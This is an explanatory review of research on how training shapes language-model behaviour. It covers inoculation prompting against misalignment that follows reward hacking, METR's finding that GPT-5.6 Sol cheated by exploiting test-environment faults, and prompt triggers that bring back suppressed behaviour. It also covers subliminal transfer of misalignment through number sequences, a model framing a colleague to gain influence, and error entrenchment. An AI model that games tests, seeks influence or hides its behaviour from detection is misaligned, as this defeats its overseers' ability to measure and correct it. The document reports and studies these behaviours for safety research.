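In their reinforcement learning experiment, MacDiarmid and colleagues added a line to the training prompt that made cheating acceptable, a method called inoculation. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its misalignment on the other tests fell by 75–90%. Africa and Holmes, citing Anthropic's reports, say the company has since used inoculation in training Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

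Two groups repeated the experiment on open models in 2026, with different results. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute found that their models usually learned to cheat, but that the wider misalignment was inconsistent. The average misalignment rate was 4.0–6.4% in the most affected runs with information about cheating in the prompt, and 5.7–12.8% among models that learned to cheat after training on documents about it. Much of this misalignment came from one test in which the model could gain influence by framing a colleague, which one model did 65% of the time.

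Golechha and colleagues compared six wordings of the training prompt on one small model and found no clear benefit from inoculation. The highest misalignment rates on two tests came from runs with inoculation prompts. This is weak evidence against the method because there was little misalignment to prevent. A reply in the comments on their post also says that the low rates and wide error bars make the result hard to interpret.

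Jose and Stastny did reproduce the benefit of inoculation prompting. They trained a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests. Models that learned to cheat without an inoculation prompt became more misaligned, while those that learned to cheat with one scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat. Each condition had five runs, so the difference is unlikely to come from one unusual seed.

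The researchers also tried giving the model the same message before reinforcement learning began, through about 56,000 invented documents that described cheating as a useful way for developers to find faults. The model then spoke well of cheating and defended it in debates. But after it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had not read the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across runs compared with their 0.25 to 0.36. The documents had changed what the model said about cheating without removing its older association between cheating and bad behaviour.

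Jose and Stastny also trained a model on documents that linked cheating to particular ethical views, and it adopted those views once it learned to cheat. Documents can therefore shape later learning by adding a new association, but replacing an old one seems harder, at least with the documents and models they tried.

Golechha and colleagues found that models learned to cheat fastest when the prompt asked them to. Even when inoculation reduces misbehaviour elsewhere, it may therefore increase cheating during training and give the model less practice at solving the tasks properly.

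### Prompts that bring the behaviour back

An inoculated model may have learned to misbehave when the prompt asks for it, so a similar prompt can still trigger bad behaviour later. Dubiński and colleagues tested this with a dataset that taught GPT-4.1 to take on Hitler's identity when a question had an unusual format. Without inoculation, the model gave his name in 31% of its answers to such questions. They inoculated it with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine of ten runs, this suppressed the behaviour when the instruction was absent, but restoring the instruction brought the rate close to 100%. Some models also gave his name after "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which shares most of its words with the training prompt but means the opposite.

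Reinforcement learning may leave weaker triggers because the model trains on its own answers. Dubiński and colleagues approximated this by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers it had written itself. Restoring the exact inoculation prompt made about 12% of its answers to unrelated questions misaligned, compared with about 22% when another model had written the training answers. Prompts with similar wording but a harmless or opposite meaning no longer had a measurable effect. But the advantage did not hold for every model.

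Africa and Holmes tried to create a trigger that users could not type. They added an invented token to the model's vocabulary, taught the model to associate it with the bad behaviour, used it as the inoculation prompt, and deleted it before release. In a Qwen model trained on reckless sports advice, typing the English instruction had made 32% of answers misaligned after ordinary inoculation with added clean examples. With the deleted-token method, the figure was 0.1%.

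The method reduced flattery much less. The Qwen model agreed with a user's wrong mathematics answer 27.4% of the time, compared with 29.8% without inoculation and 17.7% with the English version. Attackers with access to the weights could also find strange strings of text that brought back some of the reckless advice in two of the three models. Africa and Holmes conclude that their method hides the behaviour instead of deleting it.

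Moving inoculation to an earlier stage of training does not remove the problem either. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports that every training cue the researchers restored raised misalignment, often even when the cue was negated. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tests a repair that trains the model to give its normal answers even when the inoculation prompt is present. This supplies the counterexamples missing from the first round of training, but developers can include only the triggers they think of.

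Some traits are also hard to describe well enough to inoculate against. In *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment*, Jose (2026) tested prompts for one complex trait and found only one that worked. That prompt drew heavily on the instructions used to generate the training data.

### One model with three time horizons

Cheating remains common enough to distort measurements of what models can do. METR (2026), an organisation that tests advanced AI models, reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes cheated on software tasks by exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the instructions ruled out. METR uses these tasks to estimate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depends on how METR scores the attempts in which it cheated.

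| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measure of the model's ability. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. The rate may depend on the prompts and the wording of the tasks, so it does not directly measure how often the model cheats in everyday use. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

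METR finds it somewhat reassuring that the cheating was easy to see, because more dangerous tendencies would probably be visible too. METR says that if future models showed much less cheating, it could become more concerned that they had learned to avoid detection.

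## Goblin metaphors and false beliefs passed on through a model's own outputs

A reward can also strengthen a habit that nobody thought to test for. From November 2025, ChatGPT mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often in its metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward for a playful style. It also describes how the habit could pass from one model to the next through answers reused as training data.

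### A reward for playful answers

One of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose was "Nerdy". Its instructions described a playful, wise mentor who made fun of pretension. To train models in this style, OpenAI used a reward that scored how well an answer fitted it. The intended rule was roughly "be playful", but mentioning a goblin often raised the score too.

After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem alarming at the time. The rise with GPT-5.4 was larger, and OpenAI then looked at where the words appeared. The Nerdy setting produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of the goblin mentions.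 Its answers had about 78 times as many mentions each, on average, as answers under all other settings.

Instructions to be playful could explain some of this without any fault in training. OpenAI therefore used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers with and without creature words that the model had given to the same task during reinforcement learning. The Nerdy reward tended to score the answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher in 76.2% of the datasets checked. Because the answers compared were to the same task, the difference cannot be explained by some tasks calling for goblins. The percentage does not measure how much higher the scores were.

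The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were in the prompt, so the rewarded answers fitted both the rule "mention creatures when the prompt asks for the Nerdy style" and the broader rule "mention creatures". OpenAI found that during training, mentions without the Nerdy prompt rose by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it. In Anthropic's cheating experiment, by contrast, good behaviour learned in chats did not carry over to agent tasks. The reward alone therefore does not determine whether a behaviour spreads beyond the setting in which it was rewarded.

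### How the habit reached GPT-5.5

Developers often fine-tune a model on answers that it or an earlier version produced during reinforcement learning. If the reward favours goblins, more of those answers mention them, and fine-tuning on them makes the model more likely to use the word. Even a slight preference can build up this way. Suppose 0.1% of answers mention a goblin, and each round of selection is 1.5 times as likely to keep those answers as others. If each new model mentions goblins as often as its training data does, the share reaches about 5.5% after ten rounds.

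OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". The words "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" were also suspiciously common, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

In mid-March 2026, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, where mentions of goblins and gremlins were most common. Mentions by GPT-5.4 Thinking then fell. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But the habit passed to GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had without that personality.

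As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex not to mention goblins and similar creatures unless they were clearly relevant. People noticed the instruction before the company had explained it, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026). An instruction can suppress a habit without changing the weights that produce it. OpenAI also published a command that removes the instruction, for users who wanted the goblin references back.

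The Indian Express' *OpenAI's 'goblin' problem* (2026) quotes users whose software agents kept calling bugs "gremlins" and "goblins", so people outside OpenAI have seen the habit too. But only OpenAI has access to the rewards and training data, so nobody else can check its explanation. The company also does not report the most informative comparison, between GPT-5.5 and a copy trained on the same data without the creature answers. GPT-5.5 could plausibly have picked up the habit from the reused answers, but the faulty reward may also have still been in use when its training began.

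### A model that writes its own answer key

Such comparisons are practical with a small model. In *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026) planted a known error in Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with 4 billion parameters, then trained it on its own outputs.

In each round, the researchers asked the model for 3,000 tasks. For each task about the planted error, the model wrote a one-sentence description, a program to carry it out, and an input. Running the program on the input produced the answer key. The same model attempted the task eight times, seeing only the description and the input. The researchers kept the tasks on which one to seven attempts matched the key, and fine-tuned the model on up to two matching attempts from each. The updated model wrote the tasks for the next round.

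In loops like this, the computer can only establish what the program outputs. If the program implements the description incorrectly, the answer key is wrong, even though developers often describe these loops as grounded because a computer works out the answers.

The researchers used fine-tuning to plant an error in a model, which was to read "at most n" as "fewer than n". A model with this error answers 2 instead of 3 when asked how many of the numbers 3, 5, 7 and 9 are at most 7. Some of the fine-tuning examples paired questions with answers, and others paired descriptions with programs. A strong version used 500 examples of each kind, and a weak version used 100. On diagnostic cases, the strong version's model gave the answer that follows from the misreading in about 92% of attempts, and the weak version's model did so in 75%.

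### Three conditions for a correction

For the loop to correct the error directly, some tasks must meet three conditions:

- The task must touch the error, meaning that the right and wrong readings give different answers.
- The key must differ from the wrong reading's answer, and it must be right if training is to teach the truth.
- The model must reach the key in at least one of its eight attempts, or the filter discards the task.

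With the model's own programs, the key never met the second condition on the tasks the researchers checked. All 1,302 programs counted the numbers below the limit. For the list above, the key would be 2, and the filter would reject an attempt that answered 3. Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge that this result was almost guaranteed, since they had trained the model to write such programs.

They then changed only the source of the key. For each description, the model as it was before they planted the error wrote a separate program, and that program's output became the key. A control group trained on tasks unrelated to the error. The table gives the share of correct answers on diagnostic cases after three rounds.

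| Run | Before the loop | Model's own key | Unrelated tasks only | Key from the original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong planting, first seed | 3% | 0% | 2% | 58% |
| Strong planting, second seed | 3% | 1% | 2% | 28% |
| Weak planting, first seed | 5% | 2% | 4% | 23% |
| Weak planting, second seed | 5% | 3% | 4% | 29% |

The researchers continued the first run for three more rounds, and its share of right answers reached 88%.

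Training on its own answer key did not always make the model more consistent in its error. In the weakly planted runs, the wrong reading rose from 75% of answers to 83% and 88%. In the strongly planted runs it fell from about 92% to 81%, but the answers that changed became other wrong answers. The wrong reading also became less common in the control group's weak runs, again with no gain in right answers. If only the old error were counted, these declines would look like partial corrections.

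A second planted error shows why the third condition matters. The model learned to count from zero when looking for the k-th smallest number, and did so in 99–100% of attempts. For example, it gave 7 as the second smallest of 3, 5, 7 and 9. In the first round of one run, the original model's key was right on 395 of the 428 tasks checked, but the model with the planted error hardly ever matched it. A model that gives the right answer once in 1,000 attempts has only a 0.8% chance of being right at least once in eight attempts. Over six rounds, the filter let through 73 tasks of this kind, a few of them with the wrong key, and the error rate fell only from 100% to 96%.

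The error lasted because the filter removed the examples that contradicted it, not because the weights were slow to change. But the filter does not always prevent a correction. In another six-round run, the same error fell to 61%, and it had begun to fall after training on only eight such tasks. The researchers do not know why.

Correction sped up on the "at most" tasks. In the first run, 9 of these tasks passed the filter in the first round, then 38, 76 and 114 in the next three, because the model reached the right answer more often.

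The model's own programs worked much better against errors about Python itself. Python rounds ties to the nearest even number, so 54.5 becomes 54. Before the loop, the model usually rounded such ties up, giving 55. Running the program gives 54, whatever the model would have predicted. After three rounds with answer keys made by running the programs, this error fell from about 61% of answers to 4% in both runs. Running a program therefore shows what the code does, but doesn't check whether the code matches the task.

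Software testing has the same problem. Chauhan and colleagues cite a study in which tests that language models wrote after seeing the code caught 14% of its faults, compared with 25% for tests written independently.

### Counting one value too many

The corrected models began to make a new mistake. The table shows how three rules answer the question "How many of these numbers are at most 7?"

| Rule | 3, 5, 7, 9 | 3, 5, 8, 9 |
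|---|---|---|
| Intended rule: count numbers up to and including 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Planted rule: count numbers below 7 | 2 | 2 |
| Replacement rule: count up to the nearest number that is 7 or more | 3 | 3 |

The replacement rule gives the right answer on the list containing 7, a diagnostic case for the planted rule, but the wrong answer on the list without 7, a neighbour case. Testing only lists that contain 7 would make the correction look complete.

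In the run that reached 88% on diagnostic cases, the model counted too many numbers in 46% of attempts on neighbour cases, up from 7% before the loop. With random sampling turned off, it got 23 of 50 neighbour cases right, down from 37. It was most likely to overcount when the list contained a number just one above the limit. It never overcounted when no number exceeded the limit, so it was not simply adding one to every answer.

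Overcounting rose in all four runs that used the original model's key, and stayed at or below 7% with the other keys. The replacement rule described the strongly planted runs best. It accounted for only about a third to a half of the overcounts in the weakly planted runs.

The training tasks did little to rule out the replacement rule. In the runs that used the original model's key, only four of the 10,924 tasks about "at most" had a list that didn't include the limit. Nearly every correction therefore amounted to "also count the number equal to the limit", which fits both the replacement rule and the intended one. BERT had learned to answer no to passive sentences from similarly one-sided examples.

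Some of the reasoning in the training data was also wrong. The filter checked only the final answer, and two mistakes can cancel out. For the list 3, 5, 7, 9, a model could leave out the 7, wrongly include the 9, and still answer 3. Of the 840 pieces of training reasoning that the researchers could check, 11% listed a number above the limit and still matched the answer key. A third possible cause is that every planting example had the limit in its list, so the model may never have learned what to do when the limit was missing from the list. The experiment can't separate these causes.

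An error the model already made led to a similar problem. In Python, −7 % 3 is 2, but the model tended to answer −1. Adding the divisor, 3, corrects this. After training with correct keys, the model also added the divisor in 29–38% of attempts on exact divisions, up from 10% before training. For example, it answered 9 instead of 0 for −90 % 9. The rate also rose to 19% in one control run without corrective tasks, so the corrections were not the only cause.

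### Asking for the missing cases

The obvious remedy for the overcounting is to train on neighbour cases too. Chauhan and colleagues asked the model to write tasks in which the limit was not in the list, but none of the 2,061 tasks they could check met this condition. Instead, the model often put the request into the task description, for example by adding that the limit itself did not count. This makes "fewer than" the right reading, so even a program written by the original model gave the same answer as the planted error.

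Given the same request, the original model left the limit out in 27% of its tasks, so the planting had made the problem worse. But the original model also rewrote many descriptions, so neither model's tasks could test whether neighbour cases would remove the replacement rule. As a next step, the researchers suggest generating suitable lists with a simple script.

These results come from a preprint on one small model. The main comparison had four runs of three rounds each, and two runs that differed only in their seed ended at 58% and 28%. The researchers also took the key from a model they knew lacked the planted error. A developer who doesn't know which errors a model has can't pick a second model known to lack them, and models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

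### Traits passed on through number sequences

Filtering out creature words works only if the trait shows up in the words. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, July 2025) reported that a model could pick up another model's preferences from data that seemed unrelated to them. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), the version of their paper published in *Nature*, gives a fuller account.

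Researchers told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved owls, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They removed anything in the wrong format, leaving 10,000 examples of digits and punctuation. Then they fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on these examples. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy chose the owl more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before the fine-tuning. Training on numbers from a model without the owl instruction had no such effect.

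The same method also passed on misalignment. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, had it write number sequences, and removed any sequence containing one of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A fresh GPT-4.1 trained on the remaining sequences gave misaligned answers to almost 10% of neutral questions, compared with less than 1% for models trained on numbers from the control models. In a more realistic test, the researchers had the misaligned model write solutions to school mathematics problems. They kept only those with correct answers and no visible sign of misalignment, but a model trained on them still gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time.

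A model with only two weights, a and b, both starting at 0, shows how a preference can pass through unrelated outputs. The model's liking for owls is a, and its output on number prompts is a + b. Training one copy to like owls raises a to 0.1, so its output on number prompts also becomes 0.1. A second copy, starting with both weights at 0, then trains to match that output on number prompts alone. The slope is the same for both weights, so each rises to 0.05. The second copy now likes owls half as much as the first, though it saw no examples about owls. If the second copy's output on number prompts depended on b and a third weight instead, matching the first copy's output would leave its liking for owls at 0.

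Cloud and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose two copies of a model start from the same weights, and the first takes a small training step. If the second then takes a small step to imitate the first, on any inputs, that step cannot move it in the opposite direction to the first copy's step. Except in a special borderline case, it also makes the second copy better at whatever the first was trained on. The proof covers only small steps and does not show how large the effect will be after a full training run.

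The proof requires the two models to have the same starting weights, and in the experiments preferences usually passed only between such models. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly share their starting weights, did pass preferences to each other. Putting the number sequences in a prompt had no effect, which suggests that they contain no message a model could read.

Researchers still dispute how general the effect is. It was less consistent in the open models that Cloud and colleagues tried, and for some animals it did not appear at all. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains only a small set of added weights. That work concentrates on open models because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. The mathematical proof does not assume LoRA, but it sets no minimum size for the effect, so ordinary fine-tuning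 could still pass on too little to matter.

Cloud and colleagues also leave open whether later training on harmless data would remove an inherited trait. If a developer trains each model on the previous one's outputs, inspecting the data may not be enough to keep such traits out. Starting from a different base model should help, although that would not stop a visible habit such as the goblin metaphors.

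### How long published quirks last

Most known quirks do not last through many generations of models. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, published on 2 November 2026, Queen and Zou retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026. They fitted a trend to the results and called a finding expired if the trend had fallen to a fifth or less of the original effect by the end of September 2026. For example, 55% of the references ChatGPT supplied in short literature reviews in 2023 were fake, so that finding counts as expired if the trend had fallen to 11% or less.

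By this measure, 44% of the findings had expired, 34% had weakened, 16% had persisted and 6% had become stronger. The expired findings were mostly failures of ability, such as miscounting letters, inventing references and missing facts in the middle of a long text. Models had also mostly stopped giving up a right answer when a user challenged it. They still had some trouble reversing facts they had learned, as Gemini did with the invented celebrities, but less than before. The findings that persisted or grew stronger mostly concerned preferences and judgement.

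The expired findings lasted about 16 months on average after publication, according to UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, but the time varied widely. A tendency to overcomplicate simple mathematics problems disappeared after about six weeks, while a tendency to describe Black women as resilient lasted more than three years.

Academic publishing is often slower than this. *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026) mentions an April 2026 article with conclusions about generative AI in general, based on tests of only GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Much of the evidence on insecure code also comes from GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, so current models may behave differently after the same training.

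The retest is a blog post without peer review, and it doesn't measure entrenchment because it compares different models, many from different companies. A quirk may have vanished because a developer corrected it or because a new model never acquired it. An expired quirk can also remain strong in individual models. The original prompts are public, like the HANS sentence pairs, so newer models may have trained on them. These models might then answer the original questions well but still make errors on similar ones, as with the lists that contained the limit.

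Two of the three findings that grew stronger could directly affect training loops. Models used as judges favour their own writing more than before, and models have become more inclined to praise whatever a user prefers. If a developer uses a model to choose its own training examples, the model's preference for its own writing could favour its habits in every round, much as the Nerdy reward favoured goblin metaphors.

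## Running sums: examples and mistakes inside the prompt

A language model's outputs can affect its later answers before anyone trains on them, because whatever it writes in a conversation becomes part of the prompt for its next reply. Its earlier answers act much like the worked examples a user puts in a prompt, since both show the model what an answer looks like in this conversation and both can be wrong.

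### Recognising a task or learning a new rule

Suppose a prompt contains 16 film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative", followed by a new review for the model to label. The model might learn the rule from the examples, or it might only recognise that the task is to judge reviews and do it as it learned to in pretraining. High accuracy with correct labels would fit either explanation, so researchers changed the labels. The table shows the accuracy to expect in each case. With meaningless labels, an answer counts as right if it follows the pairing in the prompt. In the other rows, it has to match the true label.

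| Labels in the prompt | Model only recognises the task | Model learns from the pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | High | High |
| Random | High | About 50% |
| Swapped, so good reviews are "negative" | High | Near zero |
| Meaningless, such as "foo" and "bar" | About 50% | High |

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Min, Lyu and colleagues gave 12 models examples with random labels across 26 datasets. Scores fell by only 0–5 percentage points, which suggested that the models mostly recognised the task. The examples still helped by showing which labels were possible, what kind of text to expect and how to format an answer.

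In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) found that accuracy with random labels stayed about the same as models grew or received more examples, but accuracy with arbitrary numbers as labels rose with both. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 model did as well with the number labels as with the normal ones.

Swapped labels are a harder test because the model has to go against what the words mean. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei and colleagues, 2023), small models mostly kept giving the true labels. Measured against the true labels, the accuracy of text-davinci-002, a larger OpenAI model, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Reversing every answer would have brought it to 9.7%, so the model followed the swap most of the time. Versions of Google's PaLM models fine-tuned to follow instructions never scored below chance, while the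 originals went as low as 31%. The fine-tuning apparently made the usual meanings of the labels harder to override.

*In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) also reports that swapping labels usually made performance significantly worse. This is compatible with random labels having a small effect, because they contain no consistent rule to learn.

Papers from 2025 disagree about whether small models can learn swapped labels. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that small models matched the swapped labels on film reviews only 52–53% of the time, about the same as guessing. Its 0% rate of full override is meaningless because it counts answers that match both the true label and the swapped one, which is impossible when the two are opposites. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that every model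 tested could learn swapped labels, including models with under 1.5 billion parameters. *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought* (2025) found that an 8-billion-parameter model could do so on some tasks when it reasoned step by step. Size alone therefore doesn't determine whether a model can follow a new rule.

Examples in the prompt can also correct an expectation from pretraining. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) tested models on pictures that contradict such expectations, such as objects in unusual numbers. Without examples, the models often gave the right count almost no probability. Adding 16 examples raised that probability substantially and hardly changed the models' answers on ordinary pictures, which they already got right.

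A one-sided set of examples can have the opposite effect. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six models eight examples all labelled "cat", then asked about descriptions of dogs. Accuracy was 12% or less, compared with 51–86% when the labels were balanced. The rule "always answer cat" fits all eight examples. In one model, a single "dog" label among the eight raised accuracy from 0% to 42%. Liu also reports that the middle layers of a small Llama model contained the right answer almost every time, before later layers overrode it. But Liu scored only dog descriptions, so a layer that always favoured "dog" would have done just as well.

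The order of the examples matters too. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, found that reordering the same examples could move a model from near state-of-the-art accuracy to random guessing. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, measured the typical effect in open models and GPT-5-nano, and found that accuracy had a standard deviation of about 2.0 percentage points across orders of the same examples and 2.3 points across different sets of examples. The order that worked best on one set of mathematics problems did no better than a random order on another.

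### The length of a task without mistakes

In a long task, the model's own answers soon outnumber the user's examples. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a task that needs no planning. The prompt lists 100 common words, each with a whole number from −99 to 99. At every turn, the user gives a word and the model adds the word's number to a running total.

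If a model gets each step right with probability p, and its steps are independent, it completes H steps without a mistake with probability p^H. Setting this equal to a chosen success rate s gives

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

With s = 0.5, a model that is right 99% of the time has an even chance of getting through about 69 steps. At 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance of getting through about 693, so a gain of less than one percentage point lets it complete a task about ten times as long.

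The models fell far short of this. All but the two smallest were almost always right on the first turn, but even the best Qwen or Gemma model in the main test, which had 32 billion parameters, had less than a 50% chance of getting all of the first 15 turns right. A constant accuracy of about 95.5% per turn would give the same horizon, but the models' accuracy was lower on later turns than on early ones.

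Sinha and colleagues scored each turn by whether the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong. The table shows this scoring for four words from their sample prompt, with an invented mistake at the second turn.

| Word | Number | True total | Model's total | Update correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| alarm | 88 | 88 | 88 | Yes |
| coach | −31 | 57 | 67 | No |
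| doubt | −64 | −7 | 3 | Yes |
| cable | −32 | −39 | −29 | Yes |

The model's total is wrong from the second turn on, but it made only one mistake. The falling accuracy per turn therefore means that models made new mistakes more often, not just that old ones stayed in the total.

### Rewriting the model's history

Later turns also have longer prompts, which can lower accuracy by themselves. To separate the effect of length from that of errors, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The number of turns was the same for every share, so any difference in accuracy came from the errors.

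Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, which is the effect of length. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose, which the researchers call self-conditioning. They suggest that pretraining teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and a transcript full of wrong totals is likely to continue with another one, so the wrong totals would work like badly labelled examples.

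Larger models stayed more accurate as the number of turns grew. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 when their history was free of errors. But errors in the history still lowered their accuracy, so self-conditioning persisted even at this size.

Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering had about the same accuracy at turn 100 regardless of how many earlier answers were wrong, even when all of them were. Their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers. The training may have steered them towards the right answer instead of a likely continuation. Leaving their reasoning from earlier turns out of the prompt may also have helped. The experiment does not separate these possible causes.

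Asking an ordinary model to reason step by step was not enough. This result is less certain because the Gemma models stopped reasoning when earlier turns contained no reasoning, so the researchers had to generate that reasoning with a program, which made the history less natural.

Reasoning also helped when a model received many words in one turn. Models that answered directly could not reliably add more than six numbers. GPT-5, which reasons first, added 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy. That is about one error in every 9,750 steps, according to the horizon formula.

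The researchers also tried three other remedies:

| Remedy | Effect | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Show only the most recent turns | Large improvement | Works only if the task does not need older turns |
| Tell the model to recheck its earlier total | Early improvement in Gemma models that reasoned step by step | Fills the prompt sooner, and accuracy then collapses |
| Take a majority vote over several answers | Slight improvement | Much less effective than step-by-step reasoning of the same length |

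A shorter history suits this task unusually well because the next total depends only on the last total and the new word. With a shorter history, an agent that has to remember an instruction from an hour ago could lose it. Voting probably helps little because every answer in the vote comes from the same faulty history. Rechecking also made almost no difference to the Qwen models that already reasoned, and they sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.

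The running sum is artificial, so Sinha and colleagues also read descriptions of failed attempts at more realistic agent tasks. They judged that something similar had happened in about 20% of failures on GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks, 33% on a shopping task and 48% on household tasks in a text-based game. These are rough estimates, because an agent may repeat a mistake for the same reason it first made it, and the researchers did not rewrite the histories to rule this out.

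### A wrong count that never corrects itself

A model can also carry an error forward while following the right rule. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) had Qwen3-8B process 400 records in sequence and include a count of the records so far in each answer. When it answered without reasoning first, the model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps across 20 runs.

In another 20 runs, Serval raised one count around step 100 by 10. The model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs, and its count was still 10 too high when he checked 16 to 20 steps later. Sinha and colleagues' scoring would mark each of these later steps correct, since the model added one every time. The model was also following its instructions to carry the count forward. The wrong value persisted strongly, but this isn't evidence that the model had learned a wrong rule.

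When Serval put the true count before every later message, the model's count was correct again within two steps in all 20 runs. He then made the task harder by inserting irrelevant text before each message. Over 200 steps, the model's count went wrong in 15 of 20 runs. It never went wrong when each message also came with the true count, but it went wrong in 19 runs when neutral text of the same length replaced the true count.

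A single reminder after the first error was much less reliable. Of the 15 runs that needed one, five never recovered, and one recovered for fewer than five steps. Four recovered but later went wrong again, four recovered and stayed correct to the end, and one ended too soon to tell. The model's earlier answers can evidently outweigh even a clear correction. These results come from one author and one small model, and the reminders relied on an experimenter who always knew the true count.

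### Conversations that take a wrong turn

In ordinary conversations, an early error is often a wrong guess about what the user wants. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split complete requests into pieces and had a simulated user reveal one piece per turn. In one example, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. The melting comes last in the list of pieces. A model that answers before the melting is revealed will give three hours, and then has to change its answer to five.

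Across 15 models and six kinds of task, scores averaged 39% lower when the model received the request in parts rather than all at once. The best attempts at each request got only a little worse. Mostly, the models became less consistent, with about 50 points between their best and worst attempts at the same request. Models often answered too early, filled gaps with assumptions and then relied too heavily on those early answers.

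The table gives average scores on four of the tasks for two OpenAI models.

| How the model received the request | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original request in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, repeating all earlier pieces | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One piece per turn, then all the pieces again at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

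The second and last rows are the most useful comparison for entrenchment. In both, the model has every piece in one message before its final answer, but in the last row it also has the earlier conversation. GPT-4o scored 14 points lower with that conversation in its prompt, and GPT-4o-mini scored 18 points lower. So a user who notices that a conversation has gone wrong may do better to restate the full request in a new conversation than in the old one.

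The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 got lost about as badly as the others, which seems to conflict with the running-sum result. But in the running sum, the model had everything it needed and could work out each answer without relying on its earlier ones, whereas in the split requests, early answers had to rest on guesses. The reasoning models' answers were also 33% longer on average, and Laban and colleagues found that longer answers tended to contain more assumptions. The model may later confuse these assumptions with what the user asked for.

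*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes the problem to a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean, not to a lack of ability. It reports a much smaller drop when a second model first rewrites the user's messages as explicit instructions. This supports the explanation, although the second model also adds guidelines drawn from earlier successes and failures.

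### Self-correction without outside feedback

Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) conclude in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of research on long tasks, that asking a model to find its own mistake does not reliably improve its reasoning unless it gets some outside information. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) summarises earlier work similarly, but adds that models can often fix an error once someone tells them where it is. Finding the mistake therefore seems harder than fixing it.

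This fits the experiments on sums and counts, where telling a model to recheck its total gave mixed results, while giving it the true count at every step worked each time. In practice, the outside information could come from a program's test results, a calculator or a user who knows the answer. Without such a source, removing the old answers may be safer than asking the model to review them. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* cites a study in which researchers could sometimes leave out all of a model's earlier replies without making the conversation worse.

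Errors in a prompt don't change the model's weights, so a new conversation starts without the swapped labels, the wrong total or the misunderstood request. Some systems save information from one session for the next, and that information could include an error. An error can also reach later models if a developer trains them on the conversation, as happened with the goblin metaphors.

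## Grid puzzles and planted objectives: finding out which rule was learned

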